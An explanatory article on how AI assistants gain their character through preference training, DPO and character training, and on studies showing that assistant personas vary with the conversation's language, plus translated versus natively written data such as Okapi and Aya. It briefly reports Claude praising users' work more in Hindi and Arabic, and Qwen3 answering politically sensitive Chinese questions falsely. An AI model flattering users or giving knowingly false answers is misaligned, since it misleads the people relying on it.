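# Training an AI assistant to keep the same character in every language: multilingual preference data and character training

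## How an assistant gets its character, and what a persona gap is

An AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT is a large language model (a program that produces text piece by piece) that a developer has trained to answer people's requests in conversation. Each assistant has a recognisable manner. Assistants differ, for example, in how often they give warnings and in whether they say directly that a business plan is weak or look for something to praise first. The assistant persona is the character a model shows by default when it answers as an assistant: its tone, priorities, values and habits.

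Developers shape most of an assistant's character with training data largely in English, but people talk to the assistant in dozens of languages. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found in *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) that the values Claude expresses vary with the language of the conversation, in ways the company "didn't deliberately choose". Several kinds of training might narrow such differences, but judging these methods requires some knowledge of how an assistant gets its character.

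### From predicting text to answering requests

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a model until it predicts well what comes next in an enormous body of text. To do this, the model has to learn more than grammar. For example, to continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it has to represent what each of them wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. On their account, later training picks out one character, the Assistant, and refines it. They are unsure how complete the account is, but a useful prediction from it is that a model may learn much more from a training example than the answer, because each example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

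*The Assistant Axis* (2026) also links the default persona to a direction in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces text. According to Anthropic, roles such as consultant and analyst lie near the Assistant's end of this direction, and roles such as ghost and hermit lie at the other end. Some ordinary conversations push the model away from the Assistant's end.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, comes next. The developer collects example requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The model learns the manner of those answers along with their content, whether or not anyone planned it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of building a family of openly released models, describes engineers removing excess emojis and exclamation points from the training data. To correct an overly apologetic tone,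 they also looked for overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and limited their share of the data. Meta classes this as data cleaning, but it is also work on character. The phrases it names are English, so a filter that searches for them would miss an equally apologetic answer in Japanese.

Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer prompts, and preference training then teaches it which of its possible answers people prefer. This training uses preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more answers each and a record of which answer a judge preferred. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one.

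In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave several versions of a small Llama model the prompt "Where can I buy steroids?" The ordinary version answered, "I can't help with that." A version with a more caring character also declined, but it began to "gently suggest exploring healthier approaches". The prompt and these two answers form a preference example if the caring answer is marked as preferred and the bare refusal as rejected. Because both answers refuse, a model can learn mostly how to refuse from this pair. If the labels were swapped, it would learn to refuse curtly.

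Meta's annotators worked in much the same way. They held conversations with the models and, at each turn, compared answers from two different models. They rated how much better the preferred answer was on a four-level scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and sometimes edited it into a third, even better answer. Meta trained only on pairs from the top two levels.

### The DPO loss

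In the older way of using such data, the developer first trains a reward model, a separate model that scores answers as a human judge would. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards high-scoring answers without letting it drift too far from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a now common method that doesn't need a separate reward model.

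They start from a standard assumption about judges: the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. They then show that the best possible solution to the older, two-step problem ties each answer's reward to a ratio, namely how probable the answer is under the trained model compared with the model before preference training. The formula for the reward also contains a term that is very hard to compute. That term depends on the prompt alone, though, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another answer to the same prompt. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small. It is easiest to read in two steps. First take the shift $s(y)$, which measures how far training has moved the log-probability of an answer $y$:

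$$s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss then compares the shift of the preferred answer with the shift of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser).
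- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to the reference. With a large $\beta$, a small shift in probabilities is enough to satisfy the loss.
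- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so the shift is 0 for both answers. The loss on any pair is then $-\log\sigma(0)=-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the preferred answer by 4 log-units relative to the reference, making it about 55 times as probable as before, and lowers the rejected one by 6, to about one four-hundredth of its old probability. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value that both Meta and Maiya and colleagues used, the input to $\sigma$ is $0.1\times[4-(-6)]=1$. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. The pair also has less effect on the model's weights than it did at the start, because DPO scales each example's gradient by how wrongly the model still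 ranks the two answers, and that factor has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.27.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two shifts. If the preferred answer had fallen by 2 log-units and the rejected one by 12, the loss would be the same 0.31, although the model would be less likely than before to give the answer people liked. Meta guarded against this by adding a term that rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer.

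The formula also has no term for language. If every prompt in $\mathcal{D}$ is English, the loss doesn't measure how the model answers in Hindi. Training may still change the Hindi answers, because the same weights produce them. When training in one language changes a model's behavior in another, researchers call it cross-lingual transfer. But no part of the training tests whether this transfer happens, or whether the Hindi change resembles the English one.

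### Character training, and the pull of English

Character training is fine-tuning meant to give a model stable traits and values, usually from a written description that developers call a constitution. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, stresses that it needs no new algorithms; developers use existing ones to shape the manner of a model's answers. Anthropic made it a separate training stage with Claude 3 in 2024, and argued at the time that character is more than a product feature because traits determine "how models react to new and difficult situations".

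English already dominates in pretraining. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the language mix of unpublished pretraining data by having each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and counting the languages. English made up about 92% of the text from Llama 3.1, 75% from Gemma 3 and 73% from Qwen 3, compared with 43% of a sample of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. These are estimates, but for Llama 2, whose language mix is public, the method ranked the languages in roughly the right order.

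The later stages of training lean even more heavily toward English. Meta classed 3.01% of Llama 3's instruction examples and 5.19% of its preference comparisons as multilingual. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that most open DPO datasets are 96–99% English; the exception had about 12% in other languages, chiefly French and German. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) audited 21 post-training datasets and found that American forms outnumber British ones in all of them. Broader collections exist, such as the 78,223 preference pairs in 69 languages that *mR3* (2025) assembled.

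Part of the reason is that a useful comparison needs two decent answers and a person able to judge them, and a model with little Thai in its pretraining will not produce two decent answers in Thai. Meta trained a separate model on 90% multilingual text so that its annotators would have better material to work with. Smaller projects often use English data instead. *EstLLM* (2026), which developed an Estonian model, had no Estonian preference data and ran DPO on an English set. This choice had some support from a Finnish project, where English data alone had performed about as well as a mix of English and Finnish. That result measures general performance rather than character, so it does not show whether the Finnish assistant had the same manner as the English one.

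How much this matters for character depends on whether a model has one Assistant or several. If the same internal character answers in every language, English examples refine that character in all of them. But Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) suggest in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* that text in different languages may describe AI systems and assistants differently, so that pretraining leaves the model with somewhat different Assistants, and that uneven later training may then move them further apart. The researchers could not test this explanation because they had no access to the training data.

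### What counts as a persona gap

An assistant has a persona gap when its persona differs between languages in a way the developer did not choose.

A persona gap is a difference between languages in the assistant's persona, meaning how it behaves by default across many requests. One unusually warm reply in Arabic is weak evidence of a gap, and so is a warm reply to someone who asked for warmth. The comparison must also hold the model and the request fixed. Hindi and Russian speakers may ask about different things, so comparing their raw conversations would count a difference in topics as a difference in character.

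"Did not choose" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. A developer has chosen a difference if its constitution or its instructions to annotators call for it, directly or through a general rule such as "follow local norms of politeness", or if the developer has measured the difference and decided to keep it. The same behaviour could therefore be a gap in one company's assistant and a feature in another's. A persona gap isn't necessarily bad, since users might welcome a difference that nobody planned. Conversely, if a company deliberately flattered its customers in one market, that would be objectionable but not a persona gap. English is not the standard, so if the assistant is harsher in English than its constitution intends, the English answers are the ones to correct.

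People easily mistake other problems for a persona gap, most commonly a gap in ability. In Takase and Honda's tests on translated school mathematics problems, the open model Qwen3-32B answered 95.6% correctly in English and 74.4% in Swahili. These scores measure competence, and a model could make more mistakes in Swahili while staying just as patient and frank as in English.

Another is answering in the wrong language. Meta checked candidate training answers for this, including whether the script matched, so that someone who types Hindi in Roman letters would not get a reply in Devanagari. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) used preference pairs to keep its Hebrew model replying in the right language after it had used an outside tool. An English reply to a Hebrew question is plainly a failure, but its tone and values may be exactly what the developer wanted.

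The last is an appropriate change in politeness or register, the level of formality that suits a situation. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows ChatGPT's language or tone to change when the company adapts it to a country, but not the substance or the balance of the facts.

### Hard cases

An assistant can be more formal in Japanese than in English without having a persona gap, even though tone is part of the persona. A Japanese sentence generally has to end in a plain or a polite form, a choice that English doesn't require. If the developer wanted a courteous, friendly assistant, the polite form may simply be how courtesy sounds in Japanese. To check for a gap in tone, someone has to ask Japanese readers how the assistant comes across and compare that with the impression it makes on English readers. If it sounded like a hotel receptionist in Japanese and a helpful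 colleague in English, that would be a persona gap. It would also be a gap if the assistant's politeness in Japanese led it to give fewer warnings or disagree less.

Weaker criticism in Hindi is a more serious difference. Anthropic gives the hypothetical case of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different ideas of how good it is. Softer wording in Hindi is a fitting change of register if readers take the same verdict from it. Criticism in Hindi may often be indirect, so that a Hindi reader hears a mild "you might look at the forecast again" as a serious objection. One can check this by asking Hindi readers what verdict they took from the answer. But if the Hindi answer leaves out a flaw that the Russian one names, no convention of politeness will help the reader infer it. Unless the developer wanted gentler reviews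 in Hindi, this omission is a persona gap, and under OpenAI's rule it would be prohibited even if someone had wanted it.

Curtness in Swahili is the hardest case to classify, because it may come from the assistant's weak Swahili, its character, or both. An assistant that lacks Swahili words and idioms will write short, flat sentences, and users will find it cold whatever the cause. One rough test is to ask it, in Swahili, for a warm and thorough answer. If it can write one, its default curtness belongs to the persona; if not, limited ability is at least part of the cause. Of the 30 languages that Yoo and colleagues compared with English in Qwen3-32B, Swahili had the assistant direction that least resembled the English one, and it was also the model's weakest language on the mathematics problems. The distinction matters for the remedy, because a model that cannot write good Swahili needs more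 Swahili text, and preference examples that reward warmth will do little for it until its Swahili improves.

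## Evidence that the persona changes with the language

In its study of July 2026, Anthropic compared the values that Claude expressed in several hundred thousand real conversations in 20 languages.

### Values in Claude's conversations

The sample consists of 309,815 conversations on Claude.ai in which the user gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on whether to take a new job. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news report on the study, the conversations come from a two-week period in May 2026. Anthropic drew equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and from the 20 languages people use most on the site, which gave roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. If Hindi speakers favoured Sonnet 4.6, the warmest of the three, an unbalanced sample would have made Claude look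 warmer in Hindi even if the language itself had no effect.

The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) had compiled from conversations with older Claude models in *Values in the Wild*. Anthropic grouped values with similar meanings by hand, which left 339. For each conversation in the new study, Sonnet 4.6 then marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's answers. The labelling also covered the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

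Anthropic had 339 yes-or-no labels for 300,000 conversations, too many to interpret directly, so it used dimensionality reduction, which combines labels that tend to occur together into a few scales. For example, answers labeled "warm" are often also labeled "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" or "accurate". These two groups of values form opposite ends of a scale, and each conversation gets a position between them. Anthropic calls the four resulting scales axes. A fairly small set of values determines each axis, since 250 to 280 of the 339 contribute less than the average.

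The comparison also controls for task, topic and the user's own values. For example, if Hindi speakers write more warmly and get warm replies because of it, the controls are meant to remove that difference, leaving a result closer to Claude's default behaviour. The languages at the ends of each axis were as follows.

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Furthest toward the first end | Furthest toward the second end |
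|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | accommodation, respect for preferences | responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic | English |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | positive framing, encouragement | accuracy, transparency | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth vs. Brevity | nuance, critical thinking | brevity, compliance | English | Arabic |
| Candor vs. Execution | honesty, intellectual humility | results orientation, optimization | Dutch | Indonesian |

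Languages differed most on Warmth vs. Rigor and on Candor vs. Execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language, joked more, and affirmed the user's ideas and work more often. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details, and asked for evidence. The polite language may just be a fitting change of register, but register is a poor explanation for more praise of the same work.

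English is at one end of three of the four axes, so Claude's English persona is unusual among the 20. A developer who tests an assistant only in English therefore sees a more cautious and exacting persona than most other users do.

The differences between the three models suggest how large a shift on these axes has to be before people notice it. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations toward deference and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 toward caution, so they were 0.38 apart. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve with about the same spread for both models, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This effect is modest, and Anthropic calls the model differences small compared with the variation between conversations, but users have still remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges more than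 other models.

### How far the value labels can be trusted

The four axes capture about 15% of the variation in Claude's values that is left after the controls. Most of the variation in the 339 labels, including some that may depend on language, lies outside the axes, so two languages could have identical profiles on them and still differ in, say, how often Claude mentions family duty. The 15% is also not the share of Claude's behavior that language explains. Not all the axes pair true opposites. The Decoder reports that more warmth tended to come with less rigor, but candor and execution could appear together in one conversation. Claude's lean toward candor in Dutch therefore isn't evidence that its Dutch answers are less polished.

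A more serious worry is that a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, assigned the labels. If it associates Hindi with warmth, or reads affection into the respectful forms that Hindi grammar requires, its labels could show a difference that Hindi readers would not notice. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but does not rule out that some bias remains.

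*Beyond Surface Cues* (Shrestha, 2026) covers 89,253 texts that 12 language models wrote in English, French and Chinese. The texts seemed to reflect the culture of the language they were written in, but the original language was much harder to identify after translation, and harder still once names were removed. Some of what looks like a cultural difference may therefore be only wording and names. The study was about bias and cultural content, so the result is not direct evidence about Claude's warmth, but a labelling model has access to the same surface cues.

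The controls are also limited because they depend on labels for task and topic, and two requests with the same label can still differ. "Feedback on a business plan" might be for a school project in one language and a bank loan in another. A study can avoid this problem only by asking the same question in every language.

### The same dilemma in 13 languages

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, translated 600 questions from a public English-language advice forum into 12 other languages and put them to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The questions are about work, friends, relationships and family. For example, one person wants to know how to ask a father-in-law to stop entering the house unannounced.

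Won and Hu mainly wanted to test a shortcut for finding out how a model would advise speakers of different languages. For Korean, for example, the shortcut is to write to the model in English and begin with "You are a native Korean speaker." They compared this with asking in Korean and letting the model answer in Korean. In one part of the study, the models also had to choose between confrontation (raising the issue directly with the other person or an authority), disengagement (reducing contact) and redirection (taking an indirect route such as mediation or compromise). The table shows the share of cases in which the models chose confrontation, averaged over the 12 languages and eight models.

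| What the model received | Chose confrontation |
|---|---|
| The original English question | 34.1% |
| The question translated into the other language and back into English | 35.4% |
| The English question, with the instruction to be a native speaker of the other language | 32.3% |
| The question in the other language, with the instruction to answer in English | 30.1% |
| The question in the other language, with the instruction to answer in that language | 28.8% |

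The models recommended confrontation less often when the conversation was in another language, such as Korean or Arabic, than when it was in English (28.8% versus 34.1%). Translation errors are an unlikely cause, because questions translated into the other language and back into English led the models to recommend confrontation slightly more often than the originals did. About three-quarters of the drop was already present when the models read the question in the other language but were told to answer in English, so the language of the question apparently accounts for most of it.

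These averages combine very different results across languages and models. Confrontation fell to 23.0% in Japanese, Korean and Chinese taken together, but stayed at the English level of 34.1% in German, Dutch and Swedish. Of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 changed the most. It chose confrontation for 38.4% of the questions that had been translated and then translated back, but for only 19.3% in the other languages themselves. The corresponding figures for Google's Gemma-4-31B were 48.9% and 46.3%, so a multilingual model need not have a gap as large as Claude's.

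Having models play a native speaker in English gave misleading results. Their recommendations stayed closer to their usual English ones. The role-played answers also used more positive and friendly words than answers written in the other language, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated them less attentive to people's feelings and less concrete. In one example, a user's boyfriend says "I didn't mean to" whenever he gets feedback. Answering in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. Answering in English as a "native Korean speaker", it suggested telling him to take responsibility and stop defending himself. A developer therefore cannot check an assistant's Korean persona by having it play a Korean speaker in English, and training examples written that way would not match what the model does in Korean.

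The findings on style are weaker than those on choices of action, because Won and Hu had to translate the answers into English before comparing them, and translation can flatten tone. The judge rated the answers' attention to feelings 0.12 standard deviations below that of the English ones when only the question was in the other language, and 0.38 below when the answer was too. Some of that further drop could come from the translation. Translation does not affect the choice of action, because the model names one of three options. Both results concern the persona, because they measure the tone and priorities of the advice, but they cover only personal dilemmas from an English-language forum. They also do not show which recommendation Korean speakers would think better.

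Some parts of an assistant's persona stay the same across languages. The Argument, an online magazine, put questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, to AI models in Hindi, Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Spanish. The models mostly gave secular, liberal answers in all six. For example, they strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's, although many people around the world agree. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 questions from the same survey to Claude Sonnet, both in their original form and as requests for advice. When Claude knew the user's cultural background, it framed its answers differently but took the same positions for all 12 countries tested.

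These results are compatible with Anthropic's. An assistant can support equal schooling in every language and still praise a weak business plan more in Hindi. Developers may also have trained their models carefully on contested public questions and much less on how bluntly to review a business plan. Pourdavood's result also fits with the results for role-played native speakers. Describing someone's background to a model seems to change its advice less than writing to it in that person's language.

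### The assistant direction inside Qwen3-32B

All of these studies judge the persona by what a model writes. Yoo and colleagues looked for it in the activations of Qwen3-32B, a model from a Chinese company. For each of 31 languages, they computed the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. Earlier researchers had computed this direction only in English.

For each language they took 50 questions, such as "What advice would you give for maintaining friendships?", and 30 roles, including teacher, hacker, shaman and alien. The model answered the questions once with no role and again in each role, always in the language being tested. A second model judged how fully each answer stayed in its role, and the researchers kept only the fully role-played ones. They then averaged the activations over the words of the answers and subtracted:

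$$v_\ell=\bar h_{\ell}^{\text{default}}-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\bar h_{\ell,r}$$

Here $\bar h_{\ell}^{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers in language $\ell$ with no role, $\bar h_{\ell,r}$ is the average when it plays role $r$, and $R$ is the set of roles. Each average is a list of several thousand numbers. The difference $v_\ell$ can be pictured as an arrow from the average role-played character to the default assistant.

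To compare the arrows of two languages, Yoo and colleagues used cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two arrows point the same way and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(v_a,v_b)=\frac{v_a\cdot v_b}{\lVert v_a\rVert\,\lVert v_b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With thousands of dimensions, random vectors almost always have a similarity near 0, so even a moderate similarity means that two vectors have something in common.

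Two English runs of the whole procedure had a similarity of 0.969, which is about the highest any language could reach. The other 30 languages had an average similarity to English of 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. These similarities correspond to angles of about 14 degrees between the two English runs, 24 degrees for Spanish and 68 degrees for Swahili.

Random noise cannot account for the Swahili figure. Two Swahili runs agreed with each other at 0.886. If Swahili and English shared one direction, noise of this size would lower their measured similarity only to about 0.93, the square root of 0.886 × 0.969. The directions still seem to have related meanings. Yoo and colleagues used a tool that estimates which words a direction makes a model more likely to produce. The top word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages, and something similar,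 such as "activities", in four more. The model's Assistant therefore appears to vary with the language, but the versions are related. Intervening along a language's own direction also changed the model's behaviour slightly more than intervening along the English one.

### More text, more similar to English

Languages with more text on the web had directions closer to the English one. Yoo and colleagues measured each language's resources by its share of pages in Common Crawl, and this share had a correlation of 0.774 with similarity to English. Average similarity was 0.846 for high-resource languages such as German and Russian, 0.777 for a middle group that includes Arabic and Hindi, and 0.577 for low-resource languages such as Tamil and Swahili. In low-resource languages, the default assistant was also closer to the role-played characters. The relationship with resources held in two other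 models, strongly in Gemma 2 27B and less so in Llama 3.3 70B.

Chinese is the exception. It has one of the largest shares of Common Crawl, but its similarity to English was 0.621, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its average similarity to the other 29 non-English languages was 0.509, while those 29 averaged 0.785 among themselves. Weak ability in Chinese is unlikely to be the reason, because the Chinese arrow was the longest of all 31, meaning the model separates its default assistant from other characters more sharply in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues point out that Qwen3 models refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese, or answer them falsely, even when they know the answer. They suggest, but did not test, that the Chinese Assistant may include a rule-following component that the English one lacks.

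Problems with the method are harder to rule out for low-resource languages. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the questions and role descriptions, and no native speaker checked the translations. If they are worse in Swahili than in Spanish, that alone could make the Swahili direction look less similar to the English one. Repeating the run with the same translations would not reveal the problem.

A second possible problem is that the model may be unable to play the roles well in some languages. The judge accepted about 82% of role-played answers in high-resource languages and only 38% in low-resource ones. A model that cannot write like a shaman in Burmese will give a poor average for its roles, whatever its default persona is. Yoo and colleagues found the same correlation when they kept all the role-played answers, and a similar one when they compared only the default answers. These checks make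 it unlikely that the filter or the roles produced the pattern, but they don't establish whether the default answers differ because of character or because of weaker language skills.

A direction also gives limited information about character, so a similarity of 0.577 does not mean that the assistant is colder, blunter or less honest in that language. Anthropic's axes describe how the persona differs, but they come from Claude, and nobody has yet measured both the directions and the expressed values in the same model. It would be useful to test whether people notice a different manner in the languages with the most unusual directions.

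### Possible causes and their remedies

The three main explanations all concern training data. First, Yoo and colleagues suggest that pretraining already leaves the model with somewhat different Assistants in different languages. English examples would then refine a character that only partly governs the answers in, say, Swahili. The remedy would be either to add Swahili pretraining text that shows the intended assistant, or to do enough character training in Swahili to replace the character learned in pretraining.

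Uneven amounts of later training data could also produce a gap between languages, even if the model started with the same Assistant in all of them. Anthropic suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data. If so, the developer needs more examples in the languages with less data, and good translations of existing English examples might be enough.

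The last possibility is that the mix of training data differs between languages. Anthropic notes that professional writing might make up too much of the data in some languages, and that such text may reflect different values. Suppose most of a developer's Russian examples came from technical forums and most of its Hindi examples came from casual chat. The model could then learn to be exacting in Russian and encouraging in Hindi. More examples from the same sources would only reinforce the difference, so the developer would have to change the mix of tasks and styles.

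The evidence so far only hints at why the persona changes with the language. The amount of data could explain the link between a language's resources and its similarity to English, but a language with little web text is likely to have both few descriptions of assistants in pretraining and few examples in later training. The amount of data does not explain everything, though. Yoo and colleagues class both Dutch and Indonesian as high-resource languages, yet Claude leans furthest toward candor in one and toward execution in the other. Qwen3 is a clearer case, because its Chinese direction is unlike the rest even though its developer, a Chinese company, probably had plenty of Chinese data. Both cases suggest that the content of the data matters, but neither shows whether the relevant content came in pretraining or afterwards.

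Some of the differences may also come from conversational norms that the model has learned correctly, and Anthropic has not settled how much of the variation is desirable.

No study has yet separated these causes. Even if a developer closed the gap by translating one set of English examples into every language, the cause might remain unclear, because both the amount and the mix of data would have become equal across languages. To test the causes separately, researchers could start with a single pretrained model and measure its assistant persona in each language before any later training. They could then train some copies of the model on the same mix of examples in different amounts, and others on the same amount in different mixes. Yoo and colleagues call for controlled experiments of this kind.

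## Translated and natively written instruction data, and the Aya project

A developer who needs more training examples in a language can have a machine or a person translate existing ones, usually from English, or ask speakers of the language to write new ones, which are called natively written data. Translation takes much less labour. It also gives every language the same requests and answers, which appeals to a developer who wants the assistant to have the same character everywhere. But translation can lose part of the assistant's manner.

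### One example in translation

Suppose an English training set contains this request: "My brother-in-law wants me to put my 401(k) into his food truck. Don't sugarcoat it. Is this a terrible idea?" The answer is: "Honestly, I'd pump the brakes. You'd pay a penalty for taking the money out early, and you could lose all of it. Could you offer him a small loan instead?" The developer machine-translates both to get a German example.

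Translation usually preserves the task and the structure of the answer. The German answer still gives a verdict, then two reasons and an alternative. It is also frank, so a model trained on it can learn to put honesty ahead of pleasing the user, which is part of the persona.

The tone is more likely to suffer. Translated literally, "pump the brakes" becomes advice about driving, and the relaxed "Honestly" may sound stiff. German also has two words for "you", the familiar *du* and the formal *Sie*, and the English text doesn't show which one this assistant would use. A system that translates one sentence at a time may even switch between them within an answer. A reader who doesn't know the text was translated might mistake its slightly foreign style, which linguists call translationese, for coldness.

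The topic and its assumptions stay American. A 401(k) is a US retirement account, and the penalty comes from US tax law. The answer also assumes that one can turn down a relative and make a counter-offer, which is blunter in some countries than in others. A model trained on thousands of such examples gets a lot of practice in answering German speakers as if they were Americans.

Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, had professional annotators correct machine translations of 200 English prompts into six languages to make a set of test prompts more reliable. The corrections also indicate how common translation errors are. One prompt asked whether "Bleak" or "Weary" is a species of fish. The bleak is a small freshwater fish, but the Spanish version offered a choice between "discouraged" and "tired". An editor put in the Spanish name of the fish, which gave the answer away because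 the question is only tricky in English, where both words look like adjectives.

The annotators changed 41% of the prompts in Arabic and 86.5% in Russian, with the other four languages in between. Many corrections were small. In French, they edited 84.5% of the prompts but under 6% of the words. In Russian, they edited 37% of the words, though stricter editors could explain part of the difference. Reviewers had already removed prompts that depended on a particular place or culture, such as a question about the name of American football, so the figures mostly reflect language errors rather than foreign topics. The figures cover only prompts, but errors in the answers matter more for character, because instruction tuning teaches the model to reproduce the answers.

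### Okapi and the early translated sets

In 2023, researchers tuning a model in many languages often started by translating English data. *Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) did this for 26 languages, from Russian and Chinese to Nepali and Kannada. It took 52,000 English examples from Alpaca, a dataset that other researchers had generated with an OpenAI model, and added 106,000 more generated in the same way. ChatGPT then translated all of them. The manner of Okapi's Kannada answers therefore comes from an OpenAI model writing in English.

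Lai and colleagues translated both the requests and the answers. Other groups translated only the requests and had ChatGPT answer them in the target language, which avoids translationese. Lai and colleagues decided against this because they expected ChatGPT's faults, such as invented facts and bias, to be worse outside English. The choice also matters for character, although they don't discuss it. If ChatGPT is gentler in Hindi than in English, another company's model that learns from its Hindi answers is likely to pick up that gentleness. Translated answers avoid this problem, but they sound less natural.

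Okapi also includes preference data, which ChatGPT ranked. For each of 42,000 translated instructions in each language, the model that Lai and colleagues were training wrote several answers in that language. ChatGPT translated these into English and ranked the English versions by correctness, coherence and naturalness. Later papers disagree about where the preference data came from. The Okapi paper has "human feedback" in its title, and *IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Indonesian preference data, mistakenly says that Okapi contains human preference annotations.

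This procedure uses ChatGPT's stronger English, but translation removes much of what a speaker of the original language would notice. A German answer that wavers between *du* and *Sie* looks consistent in English, because both become "you". Okapi's rankings can reward a correct or well-organised answer, and perhaps a frank one, but they contain almost no information about whether the register is right.

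Lai and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, BLOOM and LLaMA, separately for each language. With BLOOM, the full procedure raised average accuracy from 28.2% to 30.0% on grade-school science questions and from 36.8% to 39.5% on common-sense questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, accuracy fell from 27.1% to 26.9%. Guessing would give about 25% on such tests. The gains were smaller in low-resource languages, where the science score rose only from 25.1% to 25.6%. These are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, so they don't measure character. ChatGPT had also translated the tests, so the same system shaped both the training data and the evaluation.

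Okapi dates from 2023, but researchers still use it. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) took 12,000 preference examples per language from it for DPO, so the models in that study learned from ChatGPT's judgments of English translations.

### How volunteers wrote the Aya dataset

*Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) reported that there were hardly any open instruction sets outside English that were not translations, with none in French and only a few in Chinese. The main exception is the Aya Dataset, which had already appeared in February 2024 and includes both languages.

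Cohere For AI (now called Cohere Labs), the research lab of the company Cohere, organised Aya as a volunteer project that lasted about a year. By the end, 2,997 people in 119 countries had registered on its website. Six regional leads picked 84 "language ambassadors", native speakers who found other volunteers and looked out for problems in the data. They recruited through Discord, WhatsApp, Facebook and other networks, depending on what people used locally. The website also worked on phones, and 46% of users visited it that way.

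The volunteers were unpaid, but they earned points for their examples, and a public leaderboard showed who had contributed most. The most active received certificates and project clothing. According to Singh and colleagues, many wanted their language to have a place in the digital economy. Telugu volunteers, for example, added as many poems as they could find in a traditional genre that schools teach and chatbots handle badly. The 35 Burmese volunteers made a strong start but had to withdraw when civil war broke out.

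Volunteers in the Aya project could write a new request and answer, edit an existing example, or rate someone else's edit. The examples for editing came partly from other volunteers and partly from older datasets, including machine translations. The finished dataset has 204,114 examples in 65 languages.

| How the example came about | Number |
|---|---|
| A volunteer wrote it from scratch | 138,844 |
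| A volunteer edited another volunteer's example | 43,641 |
| A volunteer edited an example made from a template | 11,013 |
| A volunteer edited a machine translation | 7,757 |
| A volunteer edited an example from xP3, an older multilingual collection | 2,859 |

About 89% of the examples began with someone writing in their own language or another they knew well. Volunteers also preferred this material, giving a thumbs-up to about 81% of the examples that other volunteers had written, compared with about 50% of those from xP3.

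The examples are spread unevenly across the languages. Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, has 14,597 examples, and Kurdish has 79. The number depended on who took part and for how long, so it doesn't follow how many people speak the language or its presence on the web. The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote all the examples, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did.

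### Whose manner the examples have

Natively written data avoids foreign topics and most stiff wording. It does not give the assistant the same character in every language, because nobody told the Aya volunteers what character to write in. Their guidelines asked for correct grammar, a clear instruction and a correct, coherent answer in full sentences, and forbade copying from other language models. The guidelines didn't cover warmth, frankness, or when to warn the user.

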